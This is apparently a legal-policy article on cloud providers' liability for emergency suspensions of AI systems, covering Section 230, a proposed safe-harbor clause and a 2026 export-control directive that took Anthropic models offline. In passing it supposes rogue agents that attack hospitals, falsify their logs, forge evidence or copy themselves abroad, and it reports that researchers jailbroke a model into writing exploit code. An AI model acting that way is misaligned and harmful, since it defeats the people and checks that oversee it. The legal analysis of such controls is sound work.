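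The court held, by two votes to one, that Section 230 does not protect a company that blocks a rival's software for anticompetitive reasons. Malwarebytes argued that it honestly objected to Enigma's programs because they scared people into downloading them. The majority said Enigma's allegations were enough for the case to continue, whether or not they proved true. Judge Johnnie Rawlinson dissented because she found no exception for competitors in the statute. She thought her colleagues' real complaint was that Congress had written it too broadly.

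*Enigma* creates a risk for Amazon, Microsoft and Google because they build AI models and also rent computers to other companies that build them. The ruling doesn't stop Google from suspending a rival's agent for attacking hospitals, but the rival could allege that Google's real aim was to hurt a competitor. If the allegation were specific enough, Google would have to go through evidence-gathering, and perhaps a trial, to show otherwise. It would help Google to have a written security standard that it had already applied to smaller customers, since a standard adopted a week before the suspension would raise the same suspicion as Malwarebytes' new criteria.

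An earlier version of the opinion would have caused more trouble because it contained broad language against blocking content based on who had supplied it. The majority removed that language when it amended the opinion, as Tushnet (2020) noted in *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc*. Cloud providers usually suspend an account or a project, not a single file, so a rule against considering the source could have made ordinary account suspensions suspect.

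A false alarm would not by itself defeat good faith. A provider that cuts off an authorised security test because a hospital sent it convincing logs has made an honest mistake, and part (A) covers what the provider "considers" objectionable. AWS's contract is stricter because it requires AWS to determine the risk *reasonably*. An honest but careless suspension could therefore breach the contract and still come within Section 230. Some judges might consider reasonableness anyway. In *Holomaxx v. Microsoft* (2011), a dispute over email filtering, a California federal court accepted that providers decide for themselves what is objectionable, but it also found that the blocked emails could reasonably be considered objectionable.

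An agent's attacks would easily count as objectionable. Enigma had argued that "otherwise objectionable" covers only sexual or violent content, like most of the words before it in the list. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, because those words have little in common, and observed that spam, malware and adware could fairly qualify. Stolen passwords and phishing emails are similar. A provider would find it harder to use the clause to defend suspending a model that has attacked nobody but might someday become dangerous. Its concern would be honest, but it could not point to any particular material.

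### Is a running program "material"?

Most of the uncertainty about AI suspensions comes from this word. When Congress wrote the clause in 1996, it wasn't thinking about a program that rents servers and breaks into companies, and neither *Zango* nor *Enigma* involved a host switching off a customer's computers.

The argument for including a running program begins with those two cases, in which the judges treated software (Zango's toolbar and Enigma's security tools) as something a provider could block under Section 230. The *Enigma* majority thought Congress had probably meant the catch-all phrase to cover unwanted online content it could not yet identify. Congress also used "material" in (c)(2), where (c)(1) has "information", and it protected limits on "availability" as well as on access. Stopping a program makes it unavailable to everyone. It would also be odd to protect a provider for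 deleting a crude computer worm but not for stopping a more sophisticated agent that does the same damage.

The argument against coverage is that the provider in such a case objects to what the program *does*. Kaspersky and Malwarebytes stopped people from downloading or using software on their own machines, whereas nobody is trying to download the agent that is attacking the hospital. The statute's other words also fit content better than conduct. Part (A) applies "whether or not such material is constitutionally protected", which is a more natural description of speech than of a rented server.

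*Song fi v. Google* (2015) supports this narrower view. YouTube had taken down a music video because it believed somebody had inflated its view count. It did not object to the video's content, and a California federal court refused to apply the clause. The Ninth Circuit later cited the decision with approval for its point that the clause does not cover everything a service dislikes.

The broad reading would also extend well beyond AI systems. If a program counts as "material", a cloud provider could stop a customer from mining cryptocurrency against its rules and have federal protection from lawsuits. It would have the same protection for shutting down a payroll system or a hospital database, provided that it honestly objected to them. A court would hesitate to find that Congress had changed the law of commercial hosting so much through a clause about offensive content.

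The narrower reading seems stronger when a provider simply cuts off computing. But part (A) protects "any action" taken *to* restrict material, so what the provider switches off need not itself be material. An agent attacks by sending out things such as phishing emails, malicious code and stolen data. A provider that stops the agent's machines to keep these from reaching anyone can argue that they are the material and that the shutdown was its way of restricting them. This argument is strongest when the provider has records of the traffic and stops only the machines that sent it. If it closes the whole account, the customer can object that the shutdown also stopped systems unrelated to the attack, such as payroll.

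### Claims for breach of contract

A suspended customer would most likely sue for breach of contract, and there is little case law on whether (c)(2) blocks that claim. The statute bars courts from holding a provider "liable on account of" a protected action and makes no exception for contract claims. In *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), the Ninth Circuit said in a footnote that (c)(2) protects providers from claims such as breach of contract when they take down a customer's posting. But *Batzel* was not a (c)(2) case, as the Ninth Circuit noted in *Zango*, so the remark does not bind later courts. Goldman's *Anti-Spyware Company Protected by 47 USC 230(c)(2)* describes (c)(2) as the little-litigated sibling of (c)(1), which helps explain why a footnote is so important.

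The customer would answer that a provider should keep the promises it chose to make. The Ninth Circuit accepted a similar argument under (c)(1) in *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), where a woman sued Yahoo for failing to remove fake profiles of her after promising to do so. The court let her pursue a claim based on the promise because Yahoo's duty came from that promise and not from being a publisher. That reasoning does not apply as directly to (c)(2)(A), which protects the act of restricting material and does not mention publishing.

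The question would seldom decide a case involving AWS, because AWS's contract already allows it to suspend a customer immediately. It would matter more under Google Cloud's earlier terms, which gave customers 24 hours to correct a violation. If *Batzel*'s footnote is right, Google could have skipped the 24 hours whenever it acted in good faith against objectionable material. Otherwise, it would have had to rely on its disputed immediate-suspension clause.

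The clause may also protect a provider from a customer who sues mainly to get its service back. Zango's claims against Kaspersky included one for an injunction, and Kaspersky won the whole case under part (B). Part (A) doesn't distinguish between plaintiffs, so if it covers a suspension, it should also defeat a claim by a clinic that lost its patient records because the provider cut off the clinic's software supplier.

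### Utilities, and which suspensions are covered now

A utility fails the first condition because the definition covers information services, systems and software providers, and an electricity supplier is none of these in any ordinary sense. Electricity "enables" access to a server only in the way that the building's cooling water does, since the server won't run without it. A utility might well act voluntarily and in good faith, but it would not be restricting material, because it cannot see what the computers are doing and would stop every program in the building at once. Section 230 displaces conflicting state laws, but there would be no conflict here, so the utility's tariff and duty to serve would apply as usual.

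| Suspension | Does (c)(2)(A) cover it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud provider deletes malware or phishing pages that an agent has stored | Very probably | Courts already accept that malware can be objectionable material |
| A cloud provider or network operator blocks an agent's attack traffic | Probably | The traffic resembles spam, which courts have let providers block |
| A cloud provider stops the machines of an agent that is attacking outsiders | Arguably | The shutdown may count as a way of restricting what the agent sends |
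| A cloud provider stops a model that has attacked nobody but looks dangerous | Probably not | The provider objects to a risk, not to any material |
| A colocation operator cuts the power to a tenant's cabinets | Doubtful | It may not be a provider, and it acts on machines, not content |
| Any firm obeys a binding government order | Almost certainly not | The action is not voluntary |
| A provider suspends a rival to help its own products | No, in the Ninth Circuit | *Enigma* |
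| A utility disconnects a data centre | No | It does not provide an interactive computer service |

The clause is least reliable for the firms that most need its protection. The large AI developers that could bring the largest damages claims against a cloud provider may also compete with it, which would let them rely on *Enigma*. A colocation operator with a vague contract may not qualify for the clause's protection at all.

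### Section 230 under attack

Recent court decisions have made the protection less valuable even where it applies. On 10 August 2026, in a case combining thousands of lawsuits over social media addiction, the Ninth Circuit held in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued. So Meta had to wait until the end of the case to appeal the trial judge's refusal to dismiss all the claims.

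The digital-rights group EFF called the result absurd and contrary to the statute's text. The text gives that view some support, since it says "no cause of action may be brought" under state laws inconsistent with the section. In Techdirt's *section 230* archive, Mike Masnick argues that the law's main benefit is getting bad cases thrown out early. Trial judges can still do that, but a provider that loses its first motion now has to keep litigating, and *Enigma* makes it fairly easy for a competitor to get past that motion. Goldman (2020), in *Ninth Circuit Doubles Down on Bad Ruling That Undermines Cybersecurity*, had already complained that Malwarebytes would probably prove its good faith eventually and so deserve the protection it had just lost. Goldman was not neutral, having represented law professors who backed Malwarebytes, but his point about cost applies equally to a cloud provider.

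Most of the other recent disputes concern (c)(1). The federal appeals courts disagree about whether it protects algorithms that recommend posts. The Third Circuit decided in 2024 that such recommendations are the platform's own speech and are not protected, while the Fourth and Ninth Circuits still take the older, broader view of the protection. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts held that Section 230 does not bar the state's claims about Instagram's addictive design, as reported in Law360's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026). Meta has asked the US Supreme Court to review a similar Nevada ruling, according to MediaPost's *Meta To SCOTUS* (2026). None of these disputes directly narrows (c)(2)(A). If anything, the Third Circuit's reasoning makes (c)(2)(A) more important, because it protects providers for their own acts, and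 a suspension is one of those acts.

Repeal would remove both provisions. In December 2025 Senators Lindsey Graham, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would end Section 230 on 1 January 2027 unless Congress enacts a replacement. Talking Points Memo's *Behind the Misguided Bipartisan Push to Muzzle Free Speech Online*, an opinion piece opposing the idea, lists two more repeal or sunset bills in the House. An AI bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn would also repeal the section, according to Fleetwood's *'TRUMP AMERICA AI Act' Repeals Section 230, Expands Liability*.

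In March 2026, at the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing for the law's thirtieth anniversary, senators from both parties largely rejected repealing Section 230 but showed little agreement on what to change instead, as Lima-Strong (2026) reported in *Transcript*. Carson told them that the law had let technology companies "escape accountability" and that Congress should not repeat the mistake with AI. He was objecting to companies that escape responsibility for harm, whereas a cloud provider that suspends a rogue agent is trying to prevent harm. Still, anyone who proposes a new liability shield modeled on Section 230 will have to explain that difference to legislators who distrust the original.

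Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee and once favoured full repeal, now fears that without Section 230 platforms would remove more speech to avoid lawsuits. Cloud providers might react similarly. Without (c)(1), they could face more claims over phishing pages and other harmful content on their servers, which would give them more reason to cut off suspicious customers. Only their contracts would protect them for doing so if (c)(2)(A) were also gone.

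## Designing a safe harbor for emergency suspensions

Congress could avoid the argument over "material" by passing a law that expressly protects suspending an AI system. The large cloud providers' contracts already limit most claims, so the law would matter mainly where a contract is vague, where the person suing never signed it, or where a court refuses to enforce its limits.

### Claims that a contract does not stop

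AWS's cap on damages does not limit claims by outsiders, such as a clinic that loses its patient records when AWS suspends the clinic's software supplier. The clinic's claim would probably fail anyway, because American courts rarely let a stranger recover purely financial losses from a careless company. A patient injured during the outage would have a better claim, but would have to show that AWS owed him a duty of care.

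New York's highest court took a narrow view of that duty in *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985). Julius Strauss fell on his building's dark stairs during the 1977 blackout and sued the utility, Consolidated Edison. His landlord held the contract for lighting the stairs, and the court refused to make the company liable to everyone in the city who might have been hurt. Another court could decide differently, especially if a cloud provider knew that its customer served hospitals.

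Customers can also avoid a cap by alleging gross negligence, meaning extreme carelessness. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), the New York court held that an alarm company could not rely on its contract if its dispatcher had been grossly negligent in ignoring fire signals from a Manhattan skyscraper. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2025, in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products*, that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury, although it can limit them for an ordinary breach. Every suspension is deliberate, so a customer suing in California would try to present it as a wilful injury.

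Utilities need a safe harbor that releases them from their duty to serve. Consolidated Edison's tariff already protected it from claims of ordinary negligence after the blackout, though a grocery chain won damages by proving gross negligence. If a law only barred damages, a regulator could still penalise a utility for disconnecting a data centre.

### What four existing shields teach

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) is the closest in subject. It allows companies to monitor their own systems for security threats, share what they find and take defensive measures. But its liability clause, in the United States Code's *Protection from liability* (2024), covers only monitoring and sharing. A cloud provider could be protected for scanning its servers for an attacking agent and passing the agent's internet addresses to the authorities, but not for switching the agent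 off.

Congress left this gap deliberately. In *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2015), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence explained that defensive measures could have a significant impact on networks "or in physical space", and that it wanted to leave the existing law on them alone. The Act's permission to take such measures also excludes any that make someone else's system unusable without consent, as happens when a colocation operator cuts the power to a tenant's cabinets. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), an overview for members of Congress, lists "implementing protective actions" among the shielded activities, but the enacted clause does not mention them, so a safe harbor for suspensions has to list suspension explicitly.

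CISA 2015 also shows how an expiry date can make a law's protections unreliable. The Act's original ten-year term ended in September 2025, and it has lapsed twice since, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). A temporary spending law now keeps it in force until 11 December 2026. IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline* (2026) reported that Congress had not agreed on another spending law as of 1 December. The House has passed an extension through 2035 as part of its annual defence bill, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). In the Senate, the committee chairman, Rand Paul, wants any long renewal to include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). An operator deciding in an emergency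 whether to cut off a tenant should not have to check whether the safe harbor has lapsed.

Copyright law does more for the customer. Section 512 of the Copyright Act, reprinted in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Law of the United States*, protects online services that remove infringing material when a copyright owner complains. Subsection (g) protects a service from claims over a good-faith removal, even if the material later turns out to be lawful. It covers "material or activity", and the word "activity" would have settled much of the argument about running programs if Section 230 had included it.

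When a service removes something it hosts because of a formal notice, it keeps this protection only if it gives the customer a way to get the material back, through a process that never requires the service to decide who is right. It must promptly tell the customer, who can then send a counter-notice declaring under penalty of perjury a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake. The service forwards the counter-notice to the complainant and must restore the material 10 to 14 business days after receiving the counter-notice, unless the complainant goes to court.

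That timetable may be tolerable for a video, but two weeks without servers could ruin a business. The procedure also covers only removals prompted by a formal notice, so a service that acts on its own suspicion can keep the protection without telling the customer or restoring anything. Cloud providers would often suspend an agent on their own suspicion, so an AI law would need to cover those suspensions as well as ones prompted by a notice.

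The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act, or PREP Act, offers much stronger protection. It shields companies and health workers who make, distribute or administer vaccines and other medical products in an emergency. The health secretary activates it by issuing a declaration that specifies the products, the threat and the dates. Under the text in the United States Code (2011), the shield even covers claims for business interruption. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, and the injured person must prove with clear and convincing evidence that the defendant acted:

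- intentionally, to achieve a wrongful purpose;
- knowingly without legal or factual justification; and
- in disregard of a known or obvious risk so great that the harm was highly likely to outweigh the benefit.

This test is too generous to providers to copy for AI suspensions. A provider that acted recklessly would keep its protection. For example, one that cut off a hospital's software supplier without reading the logs would be protected because it had no wrongful purpose. A provider that suspended a rival out of spite would also be protected from the rival's claim for lost business, because that claim involves neither death nor injury.

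Two other parts of the PREP Act are more useful. The first rewards reporting, because people who run vaccination programmes or give the products cannot be guilty of wilful misconduct if they follow official guidance and the authorities are told of any relevant serious injury within seven days of its discovery. The second authorises a Treasury fund for people killed or seriously injured by a covered product, according to *PREP Act Questions and Answers* from ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies. But the temporary shield can last a long time. The Covid-19 declaration took effect in February 2020, and HHS (2024), the health department, extended it to the end of 2029.

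Stock exchanges have the most complete protection, which judges created. In December 2003 Nasdaq halted trading in Corinthian Colleges after its share price fell suddenly, and cancelled trades made during the fall. DL Capital, a trading firm, sued because Nasdaq had let trading resume before announcing the cancellations. In *DL Capital Group v. Nasdaq* (2005), a federal appeals court held that nobody can claim damages from an exchange for carrying out its regulatory duties, even when the claim alleges fraud.

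Courts give exchanges this immunity because they do work that would otherwise fall to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which approves their rules and can punish them. The immunity does not cover an exchange's own business. After technical failures disrupted Facebook's stock-market debut on Nasdaq in 2012, a federal judge allowed investors to pursue claims about the design of Nasdaq's software. The SEC fined Nasdaq $10 million and approved a $62 million programme to compensate firms for their losses. No equivalent regulator reviews cloud providers' suspensions, so courts must be able to examine the providers' motives.

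### Recent proposals protect researchers and developers

Lawmakers and policy writers have also used the term "safe harbor" for AI rules unrelated to suspensions. Maldonado's *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* proposes safe harbors for legitimate research and development by universities, small businesses and developers of small language models. She models them partly on the rules that let security researchers report software flaws in good faith. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in 2025, would protect AI developers from some lawsuits when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their products, if the developers publish certain information about those products.

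Neither Maldonado's proposal nor the House's renewal of CISA 2015 would protect a cloud provider that cuts off an AI system. Maldonado discusses only shutdowns imposed by the government, for which she wants written notice, a chance to fix the problem, deadlines and a right of appeal. Those safeguards would suit a private suspension too. The CISA renewal would add a definition of AI, but according to MeriTalk, the law would still be mainly about sharing information.

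### A model clause

A federal safe harbor that drew on these laws could contain the following rules:

1. *Firms.* A company that rents out computing or data-centre space, or carries network traffic, is immune from lawsuits for damages over an emergency suspension of an AI system if it follows rules 2 to 5.
2. *Belief.* It honestly believes that the system is causing or about to cause serious harm outside the customer's own business, and that the customer will not stop it in time.
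3. *Evidence.* It has specific evidence and checks it against a second source. It also tries to reach the customer first, unless the delay would allow serious harm.
4. *Scope.* It takes the narrowest effective step that it can carry out in time.
5. *Notice.* It tells the customer at once, and a named federal agency within 24 hours, what it stopped, why, and whether any official asked it to.
6. *Expiry.* The immunity covers the first 72 hours of a suspension. A judge can extend it after hearing both sides.
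7. *Restoration.* The customer can answer under oath. The company then has 12 hours to restore service, fully or in stages, or to explain in writing what danger remains. If it does neither, it loses its immunity from that point on.
8. *Surviving claims.* The customer can still ask a judge to restore service. Claims under competition law survive, and so do claims for death or serious injury caused by gross negligence.
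9. *Compensation.* A fund pays part of the losses of people and businesses that did nothing to cause a false alarm.

Rule 1 excludes utilities because their tools are too blunt. A utility that fears an attack can call the data-centre operator, which the rule covers. The rule grants immunity from the lawsuit itself, so a provider that loses its first motion could appeal immediately. The Ninth Circuit no longer allows such immediate appeals under Section 230.

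#### Belief and evidence

Good faith can mean two things in law. A subjective test protects any firm that honestly believed in the danger, even one that panicked at an anonymous email. An objective test protects a firm only if a reasonable operator would have believed in the danger. The objective test would give firms little help with negligence claims, because a firm that behaved reasonably was not negligent. It would help mainly with claims for breach of contract, where a firm can be liable without being careless.

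The model clause requires an honest belief and a few checks that the operator can document. An operator that receives a hospital's logs might compare them with its own traffic records, or find that a second victim has reported the same cabinets. After either check and an attempt to call the tenant, it can act without worrying that a jury will later find the decision careless. A judge can confirm most of these steps from phone records and saved logs, without a long inquiry into what the operator was thinking.

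The clause does not say how likely the danger must be, because that depends on what is at stake. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *H* the harm that a suspension would prevent, and *L* the loss that it would cause if the alarm were false. On average, suspending does more good than harm when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *L*, or equivalently *p* > *L* / (*H* + *L*).

Suppose that an agent could do $50 million of damage and a false alarm would cost $1 million. Suspension is then worthwhile if the probability of damage is above about 2%. If the same account runs a hospital's records and a false alarm could do $25 million of harm, the probability has to exceed one in three. Nobody can calculate these figures accurately during an emergency, but they show why "more likely than not" would be a poor standard. A narrow step also reduces the harm from a false alarm (*L*), so a firm with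 weak evidence can often justify a narrow step but not a broad one.

#### Scope and notice

A cloud provider can usually block an agent's outgoing traffic or revoke its credentials before it stops any machines, and it can stop the machines before it closes the account. A colocation operator can unplug the network cable and leave the power on. Before ordering a service to block access, a judge in a copyright case must already consider whether a less burdensome method would work about as well. The model clause takes into account the time available, so a firm doesn't lose its protection because an engineer later thinks of a less disruptive option.

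The notice to the agency creates a record for the customer and the courts. It also addresses informal government pressure, which Amazon denied had influenced its decision to drop WikiLeaks. An official could still call a provider and ask for a suspension, but a provider that hid the call would lose its immunity.

#### Expiry and restoration

The 72-hour limit is a judgment call. It gives a firm time to investigate over a weekend and reach a judge, without making the customer wait for weeks. After that, the firm can keep the system off if its contract allows, but at its own legal risk.

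Copyright law's counter-notice procedure needs adapting, because a tenant can truthfully swear that it knows of no attack even when there is one. The tenant in the Brown case would do so, since the agent had falsified its logs. A sworn denial should quickly get the tenant its data back, and perhaps its machines with outgoing connections blocked. Full service could wait until the tenant had explained the suspicious traffic.

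#### Who pays for a mistake

Without rule 9, a customer that had done nothing wrong would bear the cost of a false alarm and could no longer sue. The PREP Act's fund would be a poor model for most of these losses because it covers serious injuries and deaths but not lost business. Nasdaq's compensation programme after the Facebook listing is a closer model. A levy on the protected firms could finance a similar fund, which would cover a fixed share of proven losses up to a cap.

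The firm that raised the false alarm should pay part of each claim itself, perhaps the first 10%, so that it still has a reason to be careful. A tenant that ran an aggressive security test without warning its data centre should receive less than one that gave no cause for suspicion.

### Testing the clause on three cases

#### A provider suspends a rival's model

Suppose a cloud provider sells its own AI models and also rents servers to a competing developer. Two hospitals report attacks from the developer's account, and the provider's traffic records match the hospitals' logs. The provider's managers, who are also pleased to see a competitor in trouble, call the developer, get no answer and block the account's outgoing traffic.

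The clause protects the provider because it honestly believed the evidence and took a narrow step. It doesn't matter that the provider was pleased to do so, if it would have treated any other customer the same way. The result would change if the provider had ignored similar complaints about other customers, or had closed the whole account when blocking the traffic would have been enough. Either fact would suggest a pretext, and the second would also break rule 4.

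The rival could still bring a competition claim, as Enigma did against Malwarebytes. CISA 2015 also preserves such claims. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence did not want the Act to protect anti-competitive behaviour "under the guise of cybersecurity". But the provider could then face expensive litigation over an honest suspension. A legislature could reduce that risk by having an independent security firm review any suspension of a direct competitor within 24 hours. If the reviewer agreed that the evidence justified the suspension, the rival would need specific facts to take its claim further.

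#### A false alarm cuts off a hospital

Suppose a software company keeps patient records for several hospitals on rented cloud servers. An authorised security test from its account looks like a real attack. The cloud provider checks the logs, cannot reach the company and stops every machine in the account. One hospital cannot open its records for six hours, and a patient dies after receiving a drug she was allergic to.

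Under Rule 4, the provider loses its immunity if it could have blocked the test's traffic and left the records running, because it did not take the narrowest effective step. If the account's setup prevented the provider from separating the two, the immunity holds against the software company's claim for lost revenue. The hospital could apply to the fund for its extra costs.

The patient's family could still sue, but they would have to prove gross negligence. They would have a strong case if the provider knew that the account served hospitals and ignored repeated calls about missing records. If nobody had told the provider that the account served hospitals, and it restored service within minutes of the first call, the family would probably lose. The fund would then have to compensate them, because otherwise the loss from a reasonable mistake would fall on the people least able to prevent it.

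The law could make this outcome less likely by letting customers register services that lives depend on, along with a phone number that someone answers at night. According to Maldonado, British lawmakers noted that some hospitals were using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 when the company took it offline in June 2026 to comply with a US government directive.

#### Somebody forges the evidence

An extortionist wants to shut down an online retailer. He sends the retailer's cloud provider fake logs that appear to show an AI agent on the retailer's account attacking a bank, then calls, pretending to work for the bank. If the provider had broad immunity and no duty to check the evidence, he could easily get it to suspend the retailer.

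Rule 3 makes the fraud harder because the provider has to compare the logs with another source. The provider's own records would show no such traffic to the bank, and calling the bank on its published number would expose the impostor. A provider that skipped these checks would lose its immunity, but one that did them properly would keep it even if the forger had sent real traffic from a hijacked machine on the retailer's account.

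The clause also needs to hold the forger liable. Under copyright law, anyone who knowingly makes a materially false claim of infringement must pay the damages and legal fees of the people harmed, including the service provider. Diebold, a maker of voting machines, paid $125,000 after a federal judge found in 2004 that it had misused copyright notices to suppress leaked emails. An AI law could copy this rule and likewise apply it only to people who know their claims are false, so that a hospital that misreads its own logs does not have to fear a lawsuit for reporting them.

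An anonymous extortionist in another country will probably never pay, so the fund could compensate the retailer and take over its claim against him. If a rogue agent forged the evidence to disable a company defending against it, there might be nobody to sue, and the checks before the suspension would matter much more than the remedy afterward.

### Careless firms and unwilling firms

Immunity could encourage careless suspensions, and the best-known evidence for this concern comes from copyright takedowns. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, examined a random sample from more than 108 million removal requests, most of them sent by automated systems to Google's search engine. About 4% of the requests targeted material that plainly did not match the copyrighted work. In total, nearly 30% were questionable, some because of possible fair use. An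 earlier study by Urban and Quilter (2006) found that 57% of the notices asking Google to remove links from its search index came from businesses targeting apparent competitors.

These figures describe the requests, not how Google responded, and some of the questionable requests may have been valid. Still, the figures show what can happen when complaints take little effort to file. Attackers and competitors would have similar reasons to send false reports about AI systems, and they could use software to write those reports in large numbers.

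Cloud providers would have less reason to accept reports about AI agents than copyright hosts have to accept takedown notices. A host that ignores a valid notice can lose its protection and owe damages for its customer's infringement, while it usually risks little by removing too much. A cloud provider usually risks more by suspending an agent than by ignoring a report. The takedown studies would therefore be a better guide to a law that punished firms for failing to suspend than to the model clause. The clause's checks, and the share of compensation the firm must pay, should further discourage careless suspensions, though no one has tested this combination.

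The more serious objection is that a safe harbor gives an unwilling firm no reason to act. In the earlier calculation, a purely self-interested firm gives no weight to *H*, because the harm falls on strangers. Immunity reduces the part of *L* that the firm would pay, but the firm still gains nothing by preventing the attack. CISA 2015 has the same limit, since it expressly creates no duty to warn or act for those who receive information about a threat.

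Copyright law avoids this problem by protecting service providers from most liability if they cooperate with copyright owners. The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* calls this a "grand bargain". It works because copyright law can otherwise hold providers responsible for what their customers post. Cloud providers face no similar liability that Congress could offer to lift, so Congress would first have to make them liable for ignoring credible warnings, or order them to act.

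## Government orders to shut down an AI system

In June 2026 the US government took two AI models offline worldwide by sending their developer a letter under export-control law. It relied on that law because no federal statute expressly lets an official order the shutdown of an AI system. Older emergency powers cover electricity, communications and foreign transactions, and most of them would not apply to an American company's AI agent running on leased machines. A bill before the House would create a direct shutdown power, but mainly over companies that sell access to the largest models.

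### The Fable and Mythos directive

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against its use for hacking, and gave a small group of trusted organisations access to Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report.

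At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He barred the company from giving foreign nationals access to either model, anywhere in the world, without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, but not American users. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) put the number of people affected in the hundreds of millions.

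The two sides disagree about whether this was necessary. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw, and that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities. It later reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit code. Outsiders cannot check either account, because Anthropic ran these tests itself and the government, as Maldonado points out, presented its evidence verbally.

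Lutnick's letter warned that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). It did not explain what they would use the models for. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported. He would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House beforehand. Amazon, whose researchers had supplied the evidence that led to the order, is one of Anthropic's cloud infrastructure providers.

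The shutdown ended through negotiation. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, and Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for a list of organisations that wanted to use Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models, in an announcement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July.

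By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, although it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to some future models and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks. Maldonado objects that this settlement left no published standard, so other developers cannot tell what would trigger or end such an order.

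### Whether access to a model is an export

Lutnick relied on two provisions, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department tell a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports, because a foreign military-intelligence service might otherwise obtain them. This notice, which lawyers call an "is informed" letter, takes effect at once and without public consultation. Kessler testified that it also doesn't require sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

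Whether the law supports the order depends on what Anthropic was supposedly exporting. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers three possibilities: the model's weights, its output and access to the running model. The weights best fit the legal definition of technology, but customers never receive them. A control on weights would mainly shut out Anthropic's foreign researchers, including some who might be needed to fix the flaw. Dangerous output, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might also count as technology, but that would justify cutting off every foreign user only if Anthropic's filters were inadequate, which was the point in dispute.

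The order restricted access, which the Commerce Department's earlier statements suggest is not an export. Mayer Brown notes that the department issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 treating remote use of cloud software as outside export controls, and that all three remain on its website. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

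The department's best reply may be that access allows distillation, in which somebody trains a new model on huge numbers of another model's answers and so gradually extracts its abilities. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters that giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program is not an export under the regulations, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

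Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible on its face. He mainly objects that the government acted without a standard or a defined process, and on facts the company disputed. The Cato Institute (2026) likewise argued that companies should be able to know the rules before the government enforces them. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* adds that every AI model, like all software, has vulnerabilities that need patching, so a test based only on whether a vulnerability exists would let officials shut down any model they chose.

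The courts may never settle the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, but Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which may leave the court nothing to decide. The 2018 Act also exempts these decisions from the general statute under which courts review federal agencies, so future challengers would have to show that officials had exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution.

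Even an uncertain power can influence developers. An executive order of 2 June asks them to show advanced models to the government up to 30 days before wider release, but expressly creates no mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. When a congressman asked what would make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal". A developer that declines has to consider that it might receive a letter like the one sent to Anthropic.

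An export letter would do little against the agent in the Brown case. The department could try sending one to a cloud provider that gives foreigners access to a dangerous model. But an American firm that runs an agent on U.S. machines for its own American staff isn't exporting it in any ordinary sense, at least until the agent copies itself abroad.

### What the older powers reach

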